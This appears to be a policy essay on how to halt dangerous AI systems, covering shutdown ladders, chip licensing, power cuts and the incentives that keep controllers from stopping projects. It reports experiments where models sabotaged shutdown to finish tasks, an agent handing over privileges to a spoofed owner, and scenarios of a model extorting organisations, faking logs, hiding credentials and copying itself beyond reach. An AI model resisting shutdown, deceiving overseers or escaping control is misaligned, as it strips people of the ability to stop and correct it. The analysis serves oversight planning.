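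| 2. Voluntary disconnection and revoking credentials | The developer or a cloud company | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Facility shutdown | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and operators of shared data centres | Officials have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection can defeat the effort |
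| 6. Grid disconnection | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system has computers abroad |

Monitoring still misses a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, in work described in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company wants severe alarms to shut agents down without waiting for a person.

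Revoking credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts, works because a model can act only by producing requests, such as an email to send, that ordinary software carries out. Perez points out that people can stop that software by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can block a single request, one agent or a whole company's account.

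Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These tests were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour involving resistance to shutdown was about 16%. An agent can also obey too easily. One deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who sent it and a mechanism that the agent cannot alter.

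Shutting down a model leaves its harness in place, the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness cut off from one company's model could switch to another's. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, and he thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. He may be right about what a guarantee would take, but a harness still needs a machine to run on and an account with a model provider, so investigators who can find those can stop it with much less disruption.

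Colgan and colleagues see four ways in which the earlier rungs could all fail. The developer might be unwilling to act, or it might be unable to. The AI system might control the developer's monitoring and credentials. Or people might not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about any of these by deceiving or threatening the staff. Multiplying separate probabilities of failure, as if the failures were independent, would therefore make the ladder look safer than it is.

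### A different switch for each incident

Much of the delay in an emergency could come from working out whom to call. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of an intervention, which may not be the company that built the model. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, its provider can block his account or network address without affecting other customers. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader interventions, whose different owners would have to act together.

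They suggest that whoever issues an order needs to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns the switch for that intervention, and how to reach them. Someone also has to check that the intervention worked. A government could prepare much of this in advance by keeping a list of owners with phone numbers that someone answers at night.

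Few laws help with the coordination. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. He also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and roughly 80% were classified as having no stop at all. This figure is only a rough guide, because the classification was automated and most of the incidents involved nothing like a rogue frontier model. For agents and for physical harms, the technical means to stop the system were usually missing, more so than the legal authority.

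Problems can remain even after an agent is successfully shut down. Other software may still be carrying out tasks the agent scheduled or instructions it sent. Perez compares stopping an agent to stopping a chemical plant, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion. In one of his hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Turning off the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

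### Why cutting the power may not work

Cutting the power sounds like the one method that software could not resist. Colgan and colleagues asked when officials would want to use it, and settled on the case of a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer cannot shut down the adapted copy because it has no control over it.

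One analysis found that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power to a high-risk AI system both quickly and lawfully. If the companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be a court order, with disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback. The obstacles include finding the right building, uncertainty about which agency has authority, and backup power that could keep the system running.

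The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress wrote them to keep the grid working. One lets the energy secretary order measures to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure during a grid security emergency (Federal Register, 2018). An older power covers sudden rises in demand and shortages of supply. These powers might cover an AI system that attacked the grid, but probably not one that extorted money from a data centre with a steady electricity supply.

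Officials have recently used the older power in a way that would not help stop an AI system. In 2026 the Energy Department authorised PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, to have data centres switch to their own generators when electricity was scarce. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reports that this could include disconnecting customers from the utility where that was lawful. Such an order relieves the grid but leaves the chips running. It has also been little tested in practice. In July, Spotlight PA (2026) reported that PJM had warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes but had never made them do it. A 2025 Texas law allows data centres to be cut off from the grid, but The Spokesman-Review describes it as a measure for when demand exceeds supply.

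Backup power is a physical obstacle that no change in the law would remove. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. An incident in Virginia shows how this happens. On 10 July 2024 a component failed on a high-voltage line there, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts moved to backup power, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards. In such buildings, batteries or flywheels instantly take over and power the computers while diesel engines start. Most of the load stayed off the grid for hours because, after three voltage dips in a minute, many sites remain on backup until someone reconnects them by hand.

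The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. A line failed at 7:56 a.m., and almost 3,000 megawatts of data centres disconnected from the grid. The resulting jump in voltage caused about 1,100 more to disconnect. PJM measured an overall drop of roughly 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its load at the time and the largest such event in its history. Little changed for the people inside the data centres. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a building in this position "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

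In these events the data centres disconnected themselves, so they were not tests of a deliberate shutdown. But the equipment responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause, so if officials ordered the power cut, the data centres would switch to their generators as they do in a fault. The generators would eventually run out of fuel, but a dangerous system could do its damage within hours, so officials would have to stop the generators too. Anyone able to do that would normally be on the site already and could turn off the servers.

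Some new sites will not depend on a utility. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) cites a count of 46 planned US data centres, with about 30% of all planned capacity, that would supply their own electricity. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines for its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

The finding about the law applies only to action that is both fast and lawful. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, and the Fable order suggests that a determined administration can find a statute to use within a day. Backup generators are a problem in either case. Bills to create a government kill switch mostly specify who may give the order, and Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for neglecting how anyone would carry it out.

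### Chips that need permission to run

Under a licensing scheme, a chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one version, in which a licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used that up, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence.

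Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues for this design on the ground that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. His proposal works as follows:

1. A small security circuit on the chip generates a new random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorising body.
2. If that body approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence, and it is valid only once.
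3. The circuit verifies the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that someone has unplugged cannot restart without a fresh licence.

Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, each controlling a small but essential part of it, such as some of the addition logic. A thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

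Nobody has yet built this into the chips that AI companies use. A weaker version could come sooner. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding licences through firmware, the basic software built into a device, and using security hardware that chips already have. A skilled attacker might need to break only one component of that version. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that also proposed an operating licence in 2024, said that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, according to Axios. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from MIRI, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave hardware controls their lowest readiness rating, which is for ideas without a working prototype.

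Attackers could also target the system that issues the licences. Whoever stole the signing key could approve unlimited use of every chip that relied on it. Petrie would therefore require several independent parties to sign together, and would use different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently, so the authorising body would need backups in several places. A mathematical flaw in the signature method could let someone forge licences, so Petrie wants several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. A factory could also build in a way to bypass the circuits, and inspectors would have to take sample chips apart to look for it.

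Withholding a licence may not stop a chip immediately. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate work. A regulator who refused to renew a seven-day licence might wait a week for the chip to stop. The firmware version would let a chip store several unused licences, which could make the wait longer. This delay is tolerable for a planned pause, but not for an attack in progress. New designs also take years to reach production and longer to replace older chips, so the chips already in data centres would keep running without a licence in the meantime.

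### Three places a system might be

How hard a stop is depends mostly on where the weights are and how many people can reach them.

| | A training run in one isolated building | A model running in many data centres | Weights copied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Staff on the site | The developer, cloud companies and perhaps customers | Whoever owns each machine, once investigators have found it |
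| Quickest method | End the run or switch off the chips | Withdraw access and stop every copy | Trace each copy and disconnect it |
| Effect of a power cut | Stops the run if the generators also stop | Stops one site, and the others carry on | Stops only the copies at that site |
| Who else loses service | Almost nobody | All the model's customers | Anyone sharing the machines or the network |
| Likeliest failure | The person inside does not act | Someone overlooks a private copy | One surviving copy starts again |

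A project in an isolated building is the easiest to stop because nobody has to search for the chips or the weights. One organisation owns both, along with the network, and it has no customers who would object. A frontier training run also needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it cannot continue on just a few. Staff can end the run by entering a command, disconnecting the chips from one another or turning them off.

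A stop is this easy only if someone inside the building carries it out. A remote switch needs a signal path into the building, and its operator would want a path out to confirm that it had worked. Both are connections to the outside, which an air gap rules out. A cable that carried signals only inwards would be safer, but an intruder might forge the signal, and the operator would still not know whether the chips had stopped.

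To compensate, the builders could give two people on every shift a switch each, which either could use without the other's agreement. They could also put the grid connection and the generators under a separate guard force, which could then cut power to the computers without entering the room or sending any data into it. Chip licences would also suit such a site, since a courier could bring them in on a storage device, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows. The chips would stop working if the courier stopped bringing licences.

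The random numbers still have to leave the site, which Petrie concedes may worry the owners of air-gapped data centres. He puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, which, judging by his design, must be roughly the amount for one chip. A site with 100,000 chips would then send out about a gigabyte at every renewal. Because this data would look random, it would be hard to tell apart from an encrypted message.

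A model on public sale runs in data centres around the world, many with backup systems, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes. Cutting the power to one data centre would mostly send requests to another. The developer, however, can withdraw access everywhere at once, as Anthropic did with Fable. But it may not be able to shut down a copy that a customer has licensed and runs privately, like the one in the Brown scenario. The sites that could house such a copy are also smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those where developers train models.

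Once weights have left the developer's control, a shutdown depends on finding them. Barnett and colleagues suggest that investigators might trace a rogue system by its network address. If it were running in a few data centres, those would be fairly simple to shut down. If it had spread over personal computers, or a network of hijacked ones, finding every copy might be impossible. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so spreading this way would require splitting each copy over many machines or using a smaller model, but either might be possible.

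For such a case, Barnett and colleagues offer only ideas for further research, including shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. They do not know whether these would work, and either would do enormous harm to everyone nearby. Denying the system resources is more practical. For example, cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work websites could verify that their customers are real people, which would slow the system's spread and might expose it. But Colgan and colleagues warn that if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work.

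### Keeping a project stopped

A project that has stopped still has its weights, chips and staff. Barnett and colleagues examine what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work around the world and keep it halted. They distinguish between restrictions on training models, on adapting finished models through further training, and on using models. Which of these matters depends on how late the halt comes, because a ban on training new models does nothing about a dangerous one that already exists.

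Someone has to take custody of the weights. Erasing them would prevent a restart from that point, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need, and no one could be sure that every copy was gone. Leaving them with the developer would preserve the evidence but make restarting easy. A compromise would be to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the developer, a regulator and an independent body, so that none of them could use the weights alone. Barnett and colleagues rate protecting weights as feasible but requiring significant effort.

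Governments would also need to know where the chips are, since they cannot inspect or turn off machines they have not found. Officials could start with manufacturers' shipping records and regular inspections of data centres, which Barnett and colleagues consider technically ready, unlike chips that report their own location. Moving AI chips into a small number of registered buildings would simplify the job but take considerable work. Delay makes all of this harder. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

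One plan avoids much of the tracking by halting the production of new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make them, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory had closed. But the chips already sold would remain, so the plan helps most if governments adopt it before anyone has enough computing power to build a dangerous system.

Limits on training and use then have to cover the remaining chips. Governments can already cap the computation used in a training run and station inspectors in large data centres. Software-only monitoring is less mature, and a determined operator could defeat it more easily. To limit use, authorities could restrict access to powerful models and forbid developers from publishing the weights.

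Any such ceiling becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so Barnett and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, and track leading researchers in case they join a secret project. This is the most intrusive part of the scheme, and it is hard to see how a government could enforce it without monitoring much legitimate science. The alternative is to keep lowering the ceiling until it covers computers that ordinary people own, which they hope to exempt.

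Keeping one isolated project stopped would take much less. Using existing methods, an outside inspector could seal the building, hold one of the keys to the weights and watch the chips being removed for other uses. But the staff could rebuild the model for any employer or government with enough chips.

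## Why controllers might not stop a costly project

A controller with clear criteria for shutting down a project and a working way to do it may still decide against it because it would lose too much. Sometimes that decision is a mistake, as when people keep paying for a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. The decision can also be sensible given the controller's own interests, even though it is terrible for everyone else.

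### The controller's sums

Let p be the chance that continuing the project causes a disaster, L the loss the controller would bear in that disaster, and V the value to the controller of continuing. A controller that considers only its own interests stops when p × L exceeds V, or equivalently when p exceeds V / L.

Suppose a company expects to gain $200 billion by finishing a model and would lose $1 trillion in a disaster. It would stop only if the risk of disaster were above 20%. Society as a whole might gain $400 billion from the same model and lose $100 trillion in the disaster, so it should want the project stopped at any risk above 0.4%. These figures are invented, but the gap arises because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and the rest of the damage falls on other people. At any risk between 0.4% and 20%, a company that calculated its own interests correctly would continue, and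 society would be worse off.

A rival widens the gap. Let q be the chance that a rival causes the same disaster whatever the controller does. The chance of disaster is then p + q − pq if the controller continues and q if it stops. Stopping therefore lowers that chance by only p × (1 − q), and the controller's threshold rises to V / ((1 − q) × L).

| Rival's chance of causing the disaster anyway | The company stops above | Society should want a stop above |
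|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 100%, so it never stops | 2% |

Fear of losing to the rival can also increase V. If losing the race would cost the company another $200 billion, continuing is worth $400 billion to it, and its threshold becomes 80% when the chance of a rival's disaster is 50%. Governments may reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

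All this assumes that the rival would continue even if the company stopped. If the rival would stop too, stopping would also remove the rival's 50% chance of disaster. That alone is worth $500 billion to the company, so it should stop even if its own project were safe. Much of the dispute about racing is about how rivals would respond.

### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

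When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε / µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ / (e × n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams if their enmity is halved.

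Oddly, the risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

These results depend on several assumptions. A team can always achieve perfect safety by going slower, so no team has to consider stopping. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which makes taking risks look attractive. Each team chooses only once, so it can't respond if a rival slows down.

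Changing the last assumption can reverse the finding about knowledge. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they stop for good. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, it can stop knowing that its rival will follow. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the firms can end up racing until disaster is certain. But faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

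At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference such an agreement could make. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a forecasting group's worked example, so the results are an illustration rather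 than a forecast.

Gan also separates two causes of the haste. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25%. The prize accounts for less of the gap if it is removed second. Its importance is also partly assumed, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make labs race at the assumed speed.

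*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in a race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's previous choices. A game can't reproduce the stakes of an AI project, but the result is consistent with the worry that the developer in second place is the least likely to stop.

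### Money already spent

These sums leave out past spending because stopping does not recover it. Past spending can still make a project worth continuing if it has left little to spend and much to gain. Suppose a company has spent $9 billion on a safe model, needs another $1 billion to finish it, and expects it to earn $3 billion. The project as a whole will lose $7 billion, but the company should finish it because it expects to earn $3 billion by spending $1 billion more. If a competitor's release then cuts the expected earnings to $500 million, the company should stop.

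Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because much has already gone into it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive who allocates research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division got the first $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had chosen. All then heard that the division had done well or badly and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with averages between $8 million and $9.5 million in the other three groups.

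Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in more promising projects. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure and a 2022 attempt with mixed results. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Personal responsibility may well lead people to keep investing in failing projects, but the effect is too unreliable to be the main explanation for why controllers don't stop them.

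In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether having already spent money on a project makes people more willing to continue it. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor brought out a better and cheaper one. Among students told they had already spent 90% of a $10 million budget, 41 out of 48 chose to spend the rest. Among those asked whether to put $1 million into starting such a plane, only 10 out of 60 said yes. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success, and their average estimate was 41% if they had already invested in the scenario and 34% if they had not. An AI controller with the same bias would overvalue the finished model and might also underestimate the danger.

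The plane example is weaker than it looks because, as Garland and Conlon (1998) point out, the students who had spent 90% of the money had also completed 90% of the project. They may have wanted to finish something nearly done, which is a different motive and sometimes a good one. Arkes and Blumer avoided this problem in a theatre experiment, where they sold season tickets at full price or at a randomly assigned discount. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets each and discount buyers used 3.3. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference disappeared in the second half.

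Training doesn't seem to prevent the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer also asked students to choose between two ski trips they had paid for, a $100 one and a $50 one they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, and economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester did no better than the others. So a board of finance experts is probably not protected from the effect either.

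People can also exploit the effect. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. He said that by the time opponents challenged a licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An AI project could do the same with data centres. This is a good reason to hold the first safety review before the project spends the money.

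### Doubt, careers and customers

In practice nobody knows p. Suppose three assessors put the risk at 5%, 15% and 55%. The average is 25%, above the company's threshold of 20%, but the middle estimate is 15%, below it. A controller who wants to continue the project can choose the middle estimate without lying. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisations to favour people with less cautious assessments unless something prevents it. She would give one team the sole job of estimating risk and leave others to decide what to do about it. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council recommended keeping those two tasks distinct but did not recommend assigning them to separate staff.

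Career incentives also discourage managers from stopping a project. Everyone can see the money lost when a project is stopped, but nobody finds out whether it would have caused a disaster, so a manager may look foolish even for stopping a dangerous one. Continuing usually brings promotion or profit, and if a rare catastrophe does happen, someone else may be in charge by then. Barnett and Scher (2025) add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that people who run a national AI project might have to give up power to halt it. They list how to create the right incentives as an open question.

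Chip leases, investors and customers also make a stop harder. A company that leases chips has to pay for them even while they are idle, and investors who funded the next model may refuse to provide more money without it. Customers matter less during a pause in training because they can keep using the existing model, but their dependence becomes a serious obstacle when the existing model is the dangerous one.

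### Getting used to warning signs

Even a cautious organisation can slowly stop noticing danger. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found damage. They concluded that the rings had a margin of safety, and the shuttle kept flying. Engineers found more damage after later flights, and each time they found a technical reason to accept it. Damage that had once violated the design's assumptions became normal.

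On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Challenger launched the next day and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, so following them more strictly would not have saved the crew. The pattern continued despite the reforms that followed. NASA came to accept that foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle during launches, until one such strike fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

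Controllers can mistake a run of successes for good evidence of safety. If every launch or training run carried a 5% chance of disaster, ten in a row would still succeed about 60% of the time. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a genuine alarm, which may be an early case of this mistake, although one misjudgement doesn't establish a pattern. A project could guard against it by writing down what counts as a violation before work starts, and by having someone outside the team decide whether to relax that standard later.

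### Reasons to expect a stop

In the worst cases, the people who run AI companies would die along with everyone else, so one might expect them to stop. In the simple model, raising the company's loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion lowers its threshold for stopping from 20% to 0.2%.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous loss would not deter a racer. If a rival will deploy the system anyway, waiting offers no protection from the disaster and gives up the prize. Because the racer faces the same disaster either way, its size doesn't affect the choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider two states that can each race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the harm from losing control is great enough, pausing is in each state's own interest.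 If the harm is smaller, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and states that are nearly level in the race are the most likely to keep going.

Tan's result depends on the controller having no influence over whether the disaster happens. With even a little influence, a large enough loss matters. If a rival had a 90% chance of causing the disaster anyway, a controller facing a $100 trillion loss would still stop if the risk were above 2%. Roussel and colleagues therefore seem closer to the truth about leaders who really believe they might die, but there may not be many such leaders. A leader who puts the risk at one in a thousand will continue the project, and the pressures described above all help keep that estimate low.

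A visible accident might change controllers' minds or the politics around them. Tan doubts it, because a smaller disaster would not reduce the reward for winning. Roussel and colleagues put more weight on perceptions, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An accident could also lead governments to restrain every developer at once, which would reduce the danger from rivals. The accident would have to be bad enough to frighten people but mild enough that they could still act. One that is too mild might reassure people instead, as happened at NASA when damage didn't destroy a shuttle.

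The third reason for optimism is that a brief pause costs far less than termination. If a month's delay costs a company $2 billion and a disaster would cost it $1 trillion, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume freely. When the hazard is high in this model, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its strategy. The leading firm may then pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

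Competition makes labs reluctant to pause even briefly, however. Gan calculates that a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of danger, by at least 0.083. Without a contest for the prize, the threshold would be 0.0075, about one-eleventh as much. A pause also achieves little unless someone uses the time to make the system safer. The argument for a short pause is a good reply to a controller who refuses to stop for an hour or a week, but it doesn't help much once a project needs to end.

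### Remedies and who can waive them

**Default-stop rules.** A default-stop rule halts a project unless someone formally approves continuing it. This makes a named person responsible for the decision, which gives them a career reason to be cautious, whereas career incentives usually favour continuing. But the rule doesn't change what the approver gains if the project continues, so an eager approver will still sign. US defence law has such a rule for weapons programmes whose costs grow too much, and officials have usually let the programmes continue.

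If a company writes the rule, its board can rewrite it or include an exception for competition, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. A law is harder to change, but a power to certify that work may continue is also a kind of waiver. Delaying any amendment by a year would help, because the company could still change its rules, but not in time to save a project that had just broken them.

**Independent controllers.** A controller who didn't approve the project has no past decision to defend. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and later ones. But even people who had no part in a project can be swayed by the money already spent on it. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, 37 out of 58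 students still wanted to finish it.

The stronger argument for independence is that an outsider with no shares in the company can weigh society's losses instead of the company's. But an official who gets no credit for the benefits and all the blame for an accident might stop every project, even at risks well below 0.4%. The law would have to require the controller to weigh the benefits as well as the harm from a possible accident.

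Anyone who can dismiss or ignore the controller can override the controller's decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a federal board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The Energy Department has to respond to the board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. An AI controller would need binding powers, a fixed term and a budget that the project's leaders could not cut. Rocket safety officers have some of this independence because they work for the launch range rather than for the people whose rockets they may have to destroy.

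**Compensation and liability.** Paying a company to stop reduces what it loses by stopping. If the company in the first example received $150 billion for stopping, its threshold would fall from 20% to 5%. Lowering it to society's 0.4% would take $196 billion. The offer might also encourage others to start dangerous projects in the hope of being bought out. Paying staff during a pause would be cheaper and would at least protect those who raise the alarm.

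Liability could deter a company by raising the amount it expects to lose in a disaster. To lower the threshold to 0.4%, the company would have to expect to pay $50 trillion after a disaster, far more than it could. Tan still favours liability as a deterrent before deployment, while accepting that no court could enforce it after an existential disaster. He would combine it with an agreement to share the winner's profits, which reduces the loss from coming second. Gan considers a more radical way to remove the prize: having every lab publish its discoveries at once. That would slow the labs in the model, but it would also give the discoveries to people who might misuse them, which containment is meant to prevent.

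A government that promises compensation can refuse to pay, and a future legislature can cancel the promise. The promise is more credible if the government places the money with a third party before work begins. Companies can also abandon a pledge to share profits unless it is a contract that the other companies can enforce in court.

**Agreements that bind rivals** directly address the fear that stopping is pointless. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in that model, because it covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Secrecy weakens any agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

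If one country breaks an agreement to pause AI development, the usual punishment is that the others resume development too, but that threat may not be believable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which racing from the start of a pause carries an 80% risk of disaster. At that risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race against a cheater, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk of racing enough for the threat to work. By the eleventh month, the agreement is no longer sustainable at the assumed cost of monitoring. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but in general, the more dangerous racing is, the less believable a threat to resume it becomes. An agreement therefore needs other penalties, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

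No single party can waive such an agreement for the others, which is its main advantage over a company's policy. But any party can leave, and states rarely sign treaties without an exit. A notice period helps only if it is long enough for the others to respond and they can verify that the departing state has not already restarted.

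## Costly weapons programmes and the law meant to end them

Since 2009 the United States has had a rule that stops weapons programmes by default when they go far over budget. The rule is part of the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy steered through Congress in 1982, after steep rises in the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile system. At first the act only required the Pentagon to report large overruns. According to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, McCurdy expected that the prospect of a hostile reaction would force officials to ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower was less hopeful, and compared the reports to closing the gate after the horse had "galloped off into the boondocks".

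Congress later added the threat of termination. The resulting rule has applied about two dozen times to projects that had already cost billions, which makes it a useful test for any plan to stop AI projects automatically.

### Thresholds and certification

The Pentagon measures a programme's cost per unit in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other divides only the procurement cost. Officials compare both figures with the original baseline, which is the estimate from the start of full development, and with the current baseline, which they may have revised since. A breach occurs when either figure exceeds the limit set for either baseline.

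| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme must end unless the Pentagon certifies it |

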